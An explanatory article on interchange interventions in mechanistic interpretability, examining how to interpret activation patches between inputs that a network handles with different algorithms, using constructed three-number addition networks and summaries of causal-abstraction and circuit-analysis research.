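# Interchange interventions between inputs that trigger different algorithms in a network

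## What is an interchange intervention, and how can one network use several algorithms?

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers are its internal state. In an interchange intervention, an experimenter runs the network on one input, the source, and records part of that state. The experimenter then runs the network on another input, the base, replaces the same part of the state with the recorded numbers, and lets the run finish. The output shows what the copied part does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks, use this experiment to test a guess about how a network solves a task.

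An interchange intervention is often called activation patching. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, the journal version of the theory behind the method, that this name sometimes also covers other operations, such as setting a state to zero. In what follows, "patch" means only an interchange intervention.

Some networks use different algorithms for different inputs, so the source and base runs in a patch may use different algorithms. The usual interpretation of a patch doesn't account for this, because it assumes that the network uses one algorithm for every input.

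### One patch, step by step

The standard teaching example is the addition of three numbers. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) considers a network that takes x, y and z and always outputs their sum. A person might add x and y first and then add z, and perhaps the network does the same. We can write this guess as a causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for each that computes its value from the others. Here the model has an intermediate variable S = x + y and an output S + z. A causal model of a proposed algorithm, like this one, is called the high-level model. The network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables and weights as its rules, so the experimenter can perform the same operation on both and compare the results.

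The comparison needs an alignment, which is a proposed match between S and a place in the network thought to hold x + y. It also needs a dictionary that translates the states at that place into values of S. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues build the dictionary from ordinary runs, in which they give the network and the high-level model the same input and pair the state at that place with the value of S. A state that no input produces therefore has no entry. If two inputs produce the same state but different values of S, the dictionary has conflicting entries and the high-level model fails under that alignment.

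Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. The test then runs as follows.

1. Run the network on the source and save the state at the aligned place.
2. Run the network on the base and overwrite the state at that place with the saved one.
3. Let the base run finish, with the base's own values everywhere that the patch did not touch, and read the output.
4. Do the same to the high-level model. S takes the source's value, 4 + 5 = 9, while z keeps the base's value, 3, so the predicted output is 12.

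If the network also outputs 12, the patch succeeds. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the term "counterfactual label" for the predicted value. The number 12 is useful because it is neither input's ordinary answer. The output would have stayed at 6 if the patched place had played no part in the calculation, and would have changed to 15 if it had held the sum of all three numbers.

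### From one patch to a score

One success is thin evidence, so researchers repeat the patch over many pairs and report the share that succeed. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define this share, the interchange intervention accuracy or IIA, as an average over all pairs of a base b and a source s from the set of inputs D:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|^2}\sum_{b \in D}\,\sum_{s \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{h \leftarrow h(s)}(b) = H_{S \leftarrow S(s)}(b)\,\big]$$

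N is the network and h is the aligned place. Inside the brackets, the left side of the equation is the network's output on b when h is set to its state on s, and the right side is the output of the high-level model H after the matching change to S. The bracket equals 1 when the two sides agree and 0 otherwise. The pairs are ordered because patching from s into b is a different experiment from patching from b into s.

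The sum also includes pairs in which base and source are the same input. Patching changes nothing in these pairs, so IIA on them is the network's ordinary accuracy. An IIA of 1 over all pairs means that, for the variable tested, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network, a faithful simplification of its internal computation. When the input space is too large to run every pair, researchers sample pairs. The 2025 journal definition allows any probability distribution over interventions, so an IIA figure depends on which pairs it includes.

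A network can answer every input correctly and still have an IIA below 100%. In the same 2021 paper, Geiger and colleagues give an example that computes "p and q" for two true-or-false inputs, coded as 1 and 0. The first neuron holds 0.45p + 0.05q, the second holds 0.05p + 0.5q, and the network outputs true when their sum is more than 1. This gives the right answer for all four inputs. In the proposed algorithm, the first neuron stores p and the second stores q. If we copy the first neuron's value from the source (true, false) into the base (false, true), the algorithm gets p as true from the source and q as true from the base, so it predicts true. The network adds 0.45 and 0.5, gets 0.95, and outputs false. Six of the 32 possible patches fail in this way, so the IIA is 81.25%. Since this network performs the same calculation on every input, an IIA below 100% does not prove that a network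 uses several algorithms.

An interchange intervention may also fail because the experimenter patched the wrong place. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns where to patch and allows a variable to lie along a direction that spans several neurons. The paper illustrates this with another "p and q" network, whose weights rotate the input vector by 20 degrees, so that each of its two neurons holds a mixture of p and q. If one copies the first neuron from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1), the output stays false where the algorithm predicts true. If one instead rotates both states back by 20 degrees, copies the first coordinate and rotates the result forward again, the output is true. DAS finds such rotations by gradient descent. The experimenter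 chooses a layer and the number of dimensions to swap, runs many patches, measures how far the outputs are from the high-level model's predictions, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the difference, while the network and the high-level model stay fixed. On a network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike in being equal or unequal, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 0.60. The search itself can inflate IIA, though. On untrained random networks that performed at chance, IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

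### Regimes

A regime is a set of inputs that the network handles with the same algorithm. A base and a source form a within-regime pair if they come from the same regime, and a cross-regime pair if they come from different regimes.

Some trained networks do divide their work this way. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to sort lists of numbers. Each network had two attention layers, which move information between positions in the list. Some networks came to rely on both layers, dividing the work by the size of the gap between a number and the next larger one. The first layer mostly handles small gaps, the second has the larger role at large gaps, and the two seem to work together at middling ones. Removing the second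 layer reduced accuracy on random lists to zero, but most of these networks still produced the right next number wherever the gap was exactly 1. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) includes a clearer division, in a task with one rule for retrieval and another for memorised mappings. Removing components confirmed that the two rules depend on different parts of the network.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) studied the closest case to the addition example in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, until it added three numbers between 1 and 10 without error, then used DAS to test each possible order of addition at each layer. In the middle layers, "add x and y first" scored better than the other two orders, but none of the three fitted fully. They concluded that a layer holds different partial results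 for different inputs, and they proposed combined causal models, which use different intermediate variables on different parts of the input space. The conclusion is plausible, but middling scores alone don't establish it, because a poor alignment also lowers IIA.

### A network with two known algorithms

In a trained network the regimes are themselves a guess. It helps to have a case where they are not, and the network below, constructed for this text, is one. It borrows its task and its threshold from an illustration by Pîslar and colleagues. The inputs x, y and z are whole numbers from 1 to 10. The network has a single internal site, h, and works in two steps:

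$$h = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \le 3 \\ y + z & \text{if } x > 3 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{output} = \begin{cases} h + z & \text{if } x \le 3 \\ h + x & \text{if } x > 3 \end{cases}$$

The second step takes x and z directly from the input, through connections that bypass h, and checks whether that x is above 3. A patch at h therefore changes only the number at h.

There are 1,000 possible inputs, 300 with x at most 3 and 700 with x above 3. Of the million ordered pairs, 580,000 are within-regime and 420,000 are cross-regime.

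In one within-regime patch, the base is (2, 4, 5) and the source is (1, 6, 3). Both have x at most 3, so h holds x + y. In the base run, h is 2 + 4 = 6 and the output is 6 + 5 = 11. In the source run, h is 1 + 6 = 7 and the output is 7 + 3 = 10. Copying the 7 into the base run gives 7 + 5 = 12. The high-level model "add x and y first" predicts the same result, because it adds 1 + 6 from the source to 5 from the base.

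Under the rival algorithm, "add y and z first", the copied value would be 6 + 3 = 9, and adding the base's x would give 11 instead, so this patch distinguishes the two algorithms. "Add x and y first" correctly predicts the patched output for all 90,000 pairs with x at most 3 in both inputs, while "add y and z first" does so for the 490,000 pairs with x above 3 in both.

### Why correct outputs do not show the difference

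The network's ordinary outputs don't reveal that it uses two algorithms. It computes (x + y) + z for small x and (y + z) + x for larger x, which give the same sum. A network that always added x and y first would produce the same 1,000 answers, and so would one that always added y and z first. Ordinary testing therefore cannot distinguish the three networks. *Causal Abstraction* makes the general point about LIME, a popular method that explains a model by fitting a simpler one to its input–output behaviour. LIME gives the same explanation for any two models that behave identically, even if their internal computations differ.

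Trained networks can behave the same but work differently inside, at least when one compares separate networks. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest group of internal units whose patches succeed more than 90% of the time varied in size. It was two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The paper also constructed two four-unit systems, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs follow identical probabilities at the moment of measurement. No number of input–output trials can tell these two systems apart, but a noisy recording of a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 on which system it is in about 17 trials.

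Testing a network's behaviour on unusual inputs can sometimes reveal which algorithm it uses. Gatmiry and colleagues trained sorting networks that all had perfect accuracy on random lists of the training length, whether they relied on one attention layer or two. But those that relied on one layer could not sort runs of consecutive integers, which almost never appear in training. The addition network is correct on every input it can receive, so only an experiment on h can reveal its two algorithms.

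In the patch above, both inputs came from the same regime. We can keep the base (2, 4, 5) but change the source to (7, 1, 4). The source's x is above 3, so h holds the sum of y and z, 1 + 4 = 5. The patch puts this 5 where the base run had the sum of x and y. Copying the value is as easy as before, but we now have to work out which output to expect.

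## What should happen when the two inputs use different algorithms?

"Add x and y first" predicts that this patch, which replaces the base's 6 at h with a 5, will produce 13. The source (7, 1, 4) gives S the value 7 + 1 = 8, and adding the base's z, which is 5, gives 13. The network outputs 10 instead. Its second step tests the base's x, which is 2, and so adds the base's z to the number at h, giving 5 + 5 = 10. This total is the source's y and z plus the base's z, so it includes z twice and x not at all.

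The hypothesis "add x and y first" is right about the base (2, 4, 5), even though its prediction failed. Every patch into the base from another input with x at most 3 confirms this. The network never computes x + y for the source, so the hypothesis is wrong there. We can't learn much from the failed prediction until we know what a correct hypothesis should have predicted.

### What the patch could carry

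The network gives 10 because its selector (whatever determines which algorithm runs) is the test on x, and a patch at h cannot affect that test. Other designs add three numbers equally well but respond to the patch differently.

In a variant we can call the flag network, the first step also stores a flag r, which is 1 when x is at most 3 and 2 when x is larger. The second step reads r instead of testing x. If the experimenter copies h alone, the output is 10, as before. If the experimenter copies both h and r, the base run receives the source's flag along with the 5. It then adds the base input's x instead of its z, so the output is 5 + 2 = 7.

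Another variant, the two-site network, has one site for x + y and another for y + z. It fills the site that the input's regime uses, leaves the other at 0, and later reads only the site it filled. Copying the y + z site from (7, 1, 4) into (2, 4, 5) leaves the output at 11, because the base run never reads that site.

The table gives these outputs for both directions of the patch, along with the predictions of the two single-algorithm hypotheses.

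| | Source (7, 1, 4), base (2, 4, 5) | Source (2, 4, 5), base (7, 1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves | 11 | 12 |
| Only the value moves | 5 + 5 = 10 | 6 + 7 = 13 |
| The value and the selector move | 5 + 2 = 7 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| "Add x and y first" predicts | 8 + 5 = 13 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| "Add y and z first" predicts | 5 + 2 = 7 | 9 + 7 = 16 |

In the right-hand column, (2, 4, 5) is the source and (7, 1, 4) is the base. If the selector moves with the value, the network outputs 10, as "add x and y first" predicts. The hypothesis passes the test even though the network does not add x and y first on this base.

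When the selector moves, the patched run carries out the second half of the source's algorithm on the base's remaining inputs, so a high-level model that applied the source's algorithm to every input would predict the same output. In the flag network, "add x and y first" therefore passes on all 210,000 pairs with a small-x source and a large-x base, even though the network doesn't use that algorithm on any of those bases. "Add y and z first" gets the 7 in the left-hand column for the same reason.

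We can distinguish the original network from the flag network only with a cross-regime patch, because copying the flag changes nothing when base and source have the same flag. Over the 580,000 within-regime pairs, copying h in the original network gives the same outputs as copying h and r together in the flag network.

### Combined causal models and null values

A high-level model that is right about both regimes has to include both algorithms. Pîslar and colleagues define such a model as follows. Take several causal models, numbered 1 to k, with the same input and output variables but different intermediate variables. Divide the input space into cells Δ₁ to Δₖ, one for each model. The combined causal model contains all the intermediate variables, and a variable X that comes from model j follows the rule

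$$F^*_X = \begin{cases} F^{\,j}_X & \text{if the input lies in } \Delta_j \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

On inputs in its own cell, X takes the value its original model would give it. On all other inputs, X takes a null value, ∅, which marks it as unused. In each cell, the output follows the rule of that cell's model.

Their own illustration has three cells: x at most 3, x from 4 to 6, and x above 6, where the model adds all three numbers in one step. The network in this text needs only two. Call the intermediate variables P_xy and P_yz:

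$$P_{xy} = \begin{cases} x + y & x \le 3 \\ \varnothing & x > 3 \end{cases} \qquad P_{yz} = \begin{cases} \varnothing & x \le 3 \\ y + z & x > 3 \end{cases} \qquad \text{output} = \begin{cases} P_{xy} + z & x \le 3 \\ P_{yz} + x & x > 3 \end{cases}$$

On the base (2, 4, 5), P_xy is 6, P_yz is null and the output is 11. On the source (7, 1, 4), P_xy is null, P_yz is 5 and the output is 12. The model's prediction for a patch depends on which variable we copy.

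- Copying P_xy writes a null value into a variable that the base uses. The output rule then asks for ∅ + 5. The definition provides no arithmetic for null values, so the model makes no prediction.
- Copying P_yz writes 5 into a variable that the base does not use. The output rule for x at most 3 never reads P_yz, so the model predicts no change, an output of 11.

Reversing the roles gives the same pattern. Copying P_xy from (2, 4, 5) into (7, 1, 4) writes 6 into an unused variable, so the predicted output is still the ordinary answer, 12. Copying P_yz instead writes a null value where the output rule requires a number.

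The "no change" prediction suits the two-site network, where the y + z site is idle on the base. The null value suits it less well because the network has a 0 at the unused site. Copying the x + y site from (7, 1, 4) into (2, 4, 5) therefore gives 0 + 5 = 5. A real network always has some number at the patched site and always produces some output, even where the high-level model makes no prediction.

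The combined model does worse on the original network, since it predicts 11 or makes no prediction, and the network gives 10. Both of the model's variables would have to be located at h, which the theory does not allow. In a constructive abstraction, the kind Pîslar and colleagues describe, each high-level variable has its own group of network variables, and the groups do not overlap. Their experiments are less strict, because they reuse the subspace that DAS learned for each separate model in the combined one, and nothing in that step prevents the subspaces from overlapping.

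The condition in the definition also refers only to the input. Whether P_xy is active depends on which cell (x, y, z) falls in, and patching an intermediate variable leaves (x, y, z) unchanged, so no such patch can switch the combined model to another regime. The combined model therefore cannot predict the 7 that the flag network gives when a patch changes the selector. A researcher who uses this definition has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that patches leave selectors unchanged.

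When Pîslar and colleagues assign inputs to a cell, they check the accuracy of that cell's algorithm only on pairs of inputs inside the cell, so they do not have to decide how a null value affects a score. This was enough for their purpose, which was to explain more of GPT-2 small's inputs at a given accuracy than a single algorithm could, but it leaves open how to score pairs of inputs from different cells.

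### The case for calling the patch undefined

One response is that these pairs should have no verdict. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, give every causal model a set of allowed interventions, the ones the modeller cares about. One of their examples is an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements. The high-level model keeps only each group's total and the winner. Suppose someone forces voter 3 to vote in favour. It isn't clear which high-level intervention this is, because the group's total also depends on the other 32 voters. Beckers and Halpern avoid this problem by allowing interventions only on the advertisements.

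They also give a general rule for translating a low-level intervention into a high-level one. It works in three steps.

1. Collect every low-level state in which the altered part has its new value.
2. Translate each of these states into a high-level state.
3. Check whether the result is exactly the set of high-level states in which certain variables have certain fixed values. If so, fixing those variables at those values is the high-level intervention. If not, the translation is undefined.

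We can apply the rule to "set h to 5" in the original network, with the combined causal model as the high-level model. States with h = 5 translate to P_xy = 5 and P_yz = ∅ if x is at most 3, and to P_xy = ∅ and P_yz = 5 if x is larger. No choice of fixed values for the high-level variables gives exactly this mixture, so "set h to 5" has no high-level counterpart.

The meaning of the 5 depends on x. If we also hold x at 2, every remaining state has P_xy = 5 and P_yz = ∅, so the rule gives a definite translation. The high-level model then predicts 5 + 5 = 10, which is what the network outputs. The usual definition of an interchange intervention gives a different result because it uses the value of P_xy on the source, which is null, instead of translating the copied number.

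The two procedures agree as long as each state at the patched place stands for one value of the variable. Geiger and colleagues need this condition for their dictionary between states and values, and a network that reuses one place for two quantities violates it. For example, a 5 at h means x + y on (2, 3, 1) and y + z on (7, 1, 4). Copying the state is still an ordinary operation on the network, so the result is "undefined" only relative to a particular high-level model and a particular way of translating between states and values.

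Another example from Beckers and Halpern is relevant to the "no change" prediction. Their high-level model of a 100-by-100 pixel grid has two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the counts can differ by at most 2,500. Any change to the pixels that sets one count also restricts the other, so the two variables can only be set together. P_xy and P_yz constrain each other even more tightly, since exactly one of them is null on every ordinary run. Writing 5 into P_yz while P_xy keeps its 6 describes a state that is impossible in the original network, which has a single site, but possible in the two-site network, where the experimenter can fill both.

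In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) find the same problem in physics. They doubt that it means anything to change a gas's temperature while holding its pressure and volume constant, because the ideal gas law ties the three together. Writing a null value into P_xy while holding the base's x at 2 is similarly doubtful, since by definition P_xy is null only when x is above 3.

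The flag network raises a different difficulty, because one high-level intervention has two low-level versions with different effects. "Copy the partial result" can mean copying h, which gives 10, or copying h and r, which gives 7. A high-level model with no variable for the flag cannot predict both outputs. Ibeling and Icard (2023), in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, discuss the assumption from statistics that a treatment has no such hidden versions. A high-level model may merge 300, 400, 500 and 600 mg of aspirin into "took aspirin", provided that all four doses have the same outcome. Ibeling and Icard also construct a case where two low-level versions of one high-level intervention have outcomes 0 and 1, so no high-level model that merges them can assign the intervention an outcome.

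There is a respectable case for leaving cross-regime patches out, but doing so puts fewer constraints on the high-level model. Beckers and Halpern themselves criticise an earlier, looser definition of abstraction because it constrains the high-level model very little when few interventions are allowed. In their extreme case, the only allowed intervention is to do nothing, each model has only one possible starting condition, and two completely unrelated models count as transformations of each other. Leaving out cross-regime patches is much milder, but it still removes 420,000 of the million pairs, including all the pairs that could show whether a selector is transferred along with h.

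An online post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, shows how a restricted set of inputs can mislead. In its example, two quantities in a model are equal on every input considered, but only one of them causes the output. A high-level model in which the other quantity is the cause still passes as a valid abstraction, and the error appears only on an input where the two differ. One commenter proposed that such explanations should explicitly state a condition on the inputs, in this case that the two quantities are equal. The post's author replied that the condition would ensure correct predictions but would not make the explanation a good account of the mechanism.

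A combined causal model has conditions of this kind, "x at most 3" and "x above 3", so the reply applies to it as well. The flag r never varies within one regime, so any claim about what r does there will pass.

### Giving every patch a prediction

The alternative is to change the high-level model until every patch has a predicted output. The simplest change is to merge P_xy and P_yz into one variable, P, the partial sum:

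$$P = \begin{cases} x + y & x \le 3 \\ y + z & x > 3 \end{cases} \qquad\qquad \text{output} = \begin{cases} P + z & x \le 3 \\ P + x & x > 3 \end{cases}$$

P always holds a number, so null values disappear. When P is copied from (7, 1, 4) into (2, 4, 5), the merged model predicts 10, and for the reverse patch it predicts 13. Both predictions are right for the original network, as are those for all million pairs. This is unsurprising, because the merged model uses the network's own equations, with P in place of h. The merged model is no longer strictly a combined causal model, because the definition requires each algorithm to have its own intermediate variables.

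The merged model would be a substantial claim about a trained network, because it requires the network to store x + y and y + z in the same place and with the same encoding, so that later layers treat a 5 from either sum alike. This requirement could easily fail, since the network might store the two sums along different directions of its internal state. A patch between regimes would then put the number along a direction that the base's algorithm doesn't use.

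The merged model also makes predictions about combinations that never occur in ordinary runs. When x is at most 3, x + y is at most 13. But y + z can be as large as 20, and it exceeds 13 for 28 of the 100 possible pairs of y and z. The constructed network adds a 19 the same way it adds a 9. A trained network has never had a 19 at that place when x is 2, so its training doesn't guarantee how it would respond.

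To cover the flag network, the high-level model needs the selector as a variable of its own. Let R be 1 when x is at most 3 and 2 otherwise, and let the output be P + z when R is 1 and P + x when R is 2. There are now three different patches from (7, 1, 4) into (2, 4, 5), each with a definite prediction:

- Copying P alone gives 5 + 5 = 10.
- Copying R alone leaves the base's own 6 in P and adds x instead of z, which gives 6 + 2 = 8.
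- Copying both gives 5 + 2 = 7.

The result depends on where R enters the calculation, and in this version R controls only the second step. Suppose R also determined which partial sum the first step computes, and we copied R alone before that step. The base run would then switch completely to the other algorithm, compute 4 + 5 = 9, add 2, and output 11, its ordinary answer. Because both algorithms add correctly, an output of 11 could mean either that the patch changed nothing or that it changed the entire algorithm.

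A researcher can't add a selector variable just for convenience. Beckers and Halpern consider a high-level model that copies a low-level one and adds a switch. The two models behave identically when the switch is at 1, but the high-level model does something arbitrary when it is at 0. Every low-level state corresponds to a high-level state with the switch at 1, so no experiment on the low-level model shows what happens at 0. They reject this as an abstraction because the high-level model has more detail than the system it is supposed to simplify. They therefore require every high-level state to correspond to at least one low-level state.

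The two networks differ on this requirement. In the flag network, an experimenter can set r to 2 while x stays at 2, so "x = 2, R = 2" corresponds to a real state of the network. The original network has no such state because it uses the same x for the test and the addition, so an experimenter can change the test's outcome only by changing x. A selector variable that can be set separately from x is therefore legitimate for the flag network but superfluous for the original one.

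Definite predictions require a stronger hypothesis. The merged model assumes a shared code for the two partial sums, and the selector model also assumes a place where the network stores its choice of algorithm. Pîslar and colleagues measure a hypothesis's strength by the share of inputs that it assigns to an algorithm with some internal structure. By that measure, the combined causal model with null values, the merged model and the selector model are equally strong, since each assigns all 1,000 inputs to such an algorithm. The measure counts individual inputs, so it doesn't reflect how much a hypothesis implies about pairs of inputs.

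### Does the translation need an interpretation of its own?

Both positions assume that we know which high-level intervention a patch corresponds to. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, object that causal models alone do not determine this. In their opening dialogue, Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will not change A's distribution. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but now A is always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well and asks him to do it properly. She is satisfied only when A's distribution stays as she predicted.

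Sofia's model cannot fail under her way of counting. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if an action counts as a given intervention only when it produces the effects that the model predicts, then no experiment can refute a model that fits the ordinary data. They also prove that four requirements, each reasonable by itself, together imply this circular reading. One is that an action that behaves exactly like an intervention in the model should count as that intervention.

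"The selector moved too" can be an answer of Sofia's kind. Suppose that a researcher who holds the selector model patches some place in a trained network from (7, 1, 4) into (2, 4, 5). Under the selector model, an output of 10 means that the patch moved only P, 7 means that it moved both P and R, 8 means that it moved only R, and 11 means that it moved neither. An output of 13 would still count against the model, but four different results are compatible with it if the researcher may decide what the patch moved after seeing the output.

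Jørgensen and colleagues extend the objection into an infinite regress. Theories of causal abstraction translate low-level interventions into high-level ones, but someone must first decide which low-level intervention an action was, and this seems to require a model at a still lower level. They make an exception for neural networks, which are themselves causal models, so the meaning of intervening on an activation seems unambiguous. The exception is sound, and it stops the regress in our case, because nobody can dispute that a 5 replaced a 6 at h or that r kept its value.

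It doesn't settle what the 5 stands for, which is what the disagreement over cross-regime patches is about. One of their examples has the same structure. A low-level model has a single number from 1 to 4, and a high-level model represents it by two binary digits. Setting the number to 1 sets both digits to 0. Someone who describes this as "setting the second digit to 0" will wrongly expect the first digit to vary freely. Beckers and Halpern's translation rule avoids this mistake by translating the change as setting both digits. But the rule requires a complete mapping between low-level and high-level states, and for a trained network that mapping is part of the hypothesis under test.

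Distributed alignment search runs the risk of circularity because it chooses what to patch by how well the outputs match the predictions. Suppose it is run on the flag network with "add x and y first" as the high-level model and with pairs drawn from all inputs. Including the selector r in the subspace would not lower the score on pairs within the small-x regime, and it would produce a match on every pair with a small-x source and a large-x base. The search would therefore score higher by patching r, even though the high-level model is false for large-x inputs.

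Jørgensen and colleagues describe several ways to avoid the circularity, and one of them suits patches well. It counts every action as an intervention on a single variable, so an action that in fact changes two variables can refute the model. Here, the researcher states before the experiment that copying a certain place sets P and nothing else. An output of 7 then counts against that statement, and the researcher cannot explain it away by saying that R also changed. If the researcher believes that the network stores a selector, the selector needs its own place, also named in advance. The predictions are then 10 for copying the first place, 8 for copying the second and 7 for copying both. A wrong output in any of the three cases would show that the high-level model or the alignment is wrong, but not which.

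## How can one establish that two inputs use different algorithms?

Suppose a patch between two inputs fails in a trained network, and a researcher explains the failure by saying that the inputs belong to different regimes. If the failed patch is the only evidence for the two regimes, the explanation is circular. A poor alignment or a wrong high-level model would explain the failure just as well.

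The "p and q" network with an IIA of 81.25% illustrates the danger. All six of its failed patches are between two of the inputs (true, false), (false, true) and (true, true). Suppose someone puts those three inputs into separate groups and adds (false, false) to the group containing (true, false). IIA within the groups is then 100%, and the network seems to have three regimes, although it performs the same calculation on every input.

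A claim about regimes therefore needs evidence other than the failures it is supposed to explain.

### Different circuits, one computation

One possible sign is that the two inputs need different circuits. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that can perform a task more or less by itself. However, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this inference and found that a network can use the same algorithm for groups of inputs that need different circuits.

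The main task was copying. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distractor words, and then the first five words again. The model had to produce the target. Outside the control condition, all the words in a prompt came from one of four frequency bands, so they were about equally common in the model's training data. The control condition sampled words from all four bands according to their frequency, and the copying rule was the same in every condition.

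The researchers used five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They searched for circuits with ACDC, an automated method that tests connections one at a time. ACDC replaces the signal on a connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the five repeated words, and deletes the connection if the output barely changes. The researchers ran three searches for each model and condition, each with new prompts, and obtained 75 circuits.

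Circuits from different bands differed slightly more than circuits from the same band, and this gap was statistically reliable in all five models. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 37% of their combined connections, compared with 39% for two circuits from the same band, so most of the variation came from the search itself.

To see whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those that the search had found for only one. If the added connections did something special for rare words, they should have helped mainly with rare words. Instead, on average, they helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as their own. In models of 160 million parameters and above, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common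 connections alone and a full circuit. The researchers call this mismatch between structure and function "phantom specialization".

The researchers also ran interchange interventions on the complete models. For each ordered pair of bands, they took 100 pairs of prompts, copied the model's entire state at the last position of the prompt, and counted a success if the model then produced the source's target word. They report IIA at the layer where it was highest.

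| Model size (parameters) | Patched after layer | IIA, same band | IIA, different bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 6 of 6 | 0.466 | 0.466 |
| 160 million | 12 of 12 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| 410 million | 24 of 24 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| 1 billion | 14 of 16 | 0.986 | 0.985 |
| 1.4 billion | 22 of 24 | 0.968 | 0.972 |

In the four larger models, IIA was at least 0.94 for every pair of different bands. In all five models, the average IIA within bands differed from the average across bands by at most 0.004.

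These figures are weaker evidence for a single algorithm than they seem. In the three smallest models, the patch came after the last layer. The only remaining step turns the final state into a prediction, and it uses only the position that the patch replaced, so the patched model had to repeat the source run's prediction. IIA there measures ordinary accuracy, and it is low in the smallest model because that model copies poorly. Copying the finished answer of our addition network from (7, 1, 4) into (2, 4, 5) would likewise give 12, even though the two inputs use different algorithms. In the two largest models, two layers remained after the patch, so the test could have failed, but it still covered only the end of the calculation.

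The better evidence is that the circuits transfer between bands, but it also has limits. The test could reliably detect a band-specific advantage only if it raised accuracy by at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model. The test also treated each connection as a single unit across the whole prompt, so it could have missed differences between bands in the prompt positions where the model used a connection.

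The researchers read off the model's provisional prediction after each layer. It settled later for rare words, at 78% to 90% of the model's depth, than for common words, at 61% to 72%. A patch at a middle layer between a rare-word prompt and a common-word prompt could therefore fail simply because the prediction had settled in one run but not in the other.

Circuits can also differ because of the analysis, even when the inputs' regime stays the same. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) changed only the search settings, keeping the model (GPT-2 small) and the task (completing a sentence with the correct one of two names) fixed. Across 7,561 combinations of settings, the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The circuits were not functionally interchangeable either, with agreement barely above chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). A comparison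 between groups of inputs should therefore at least use the same settings for both, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did.

### A control with two known routes

Finding no difference between the bands means little if the method could not have detected one. The researchers therefore built a task that requires two different rules and trained ten small transformers on it. Each prompt had a cue token, six random tokens, and a query that repeated one of the six. One cue required the model to find the query's earlier occurrence and give the token that followed it. The other required it to ignore the six tokens and answer from a fixed table memorised during training. Prompts that differed only in the cue could therefore require different answers.

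Seven of the ten models learned both rules with at least 99% accuracy. Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked that the two rules depended on different parts of these models. In the last three of the four layers, they ablated (disabled) either all the attention heads or all the MLPs, which process each position separately, by replacing each component's output with its average value. A model passed if one ablation lowered its accuracy on one rule by at least 50 percentage points while keeping accuracy on the other within 10 points of normal, and the other ablation did the reverse.

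Six of the seven models passed the check. In one of them, ablating attention reduced copying from 100% to 0% and left the memorised answers at 100%. Ablating the MLPs reduced the memorised answers to 20% and left copying at 99%. The seventh failed because its memorised route also used attention.

In the six models that passed, the circuit search found a clear difference between the two routes. Circuits from separate searches on the same route transferred almost perfectly, with accuracy on new data 0.999 times that on their own data. The comparison across routes uses a different measure, transfer efficiency, which is the benefit that connections specific to one condition bring to other conditions, divided by the benefit they bring to their own. It was about −0.06 between the two routes, so connections specific to one route did not help the other. Across the frequency bands, transfer efficiency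 had been 0.81 to 0.97.

This control tested only whether circuits transfer. There is good independent evidence that the copying route and the memorised route differ, but the paper reports no interchange interventions between them. Even the signals that the search substituted came from prompts with the same cue. The paired prompts, which differ only in the cue, would be well suited to such interventions.

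### What selective ablation can miss

The check on the seven models is an example of selective ablation, in which disabling one part of a network harms performance on only one group of inputs and disabling another part harms performance on only the other group. It also works in some large pretrained models. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) identified one set of attention heads that copy text token by token and another set that copy the meaning of whole words. Ablating the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b left the model unable to copy nonsense but still able to translate words and give synonyms. Ablating the word-copying heads made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Two other models behaved similarly, while the results for a fourth, Pythia-6.9b, were less clear.

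The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, because each set of heads can copy them. Ablation therefore doesn't show which route the intact model uses for an English word, or whether it uses both at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false findings in the field, describes the related problem that a redundant pathway may compensate for a disabled one, so an ablation can leave the output unchanged even though the intact model used the disabled pathway.

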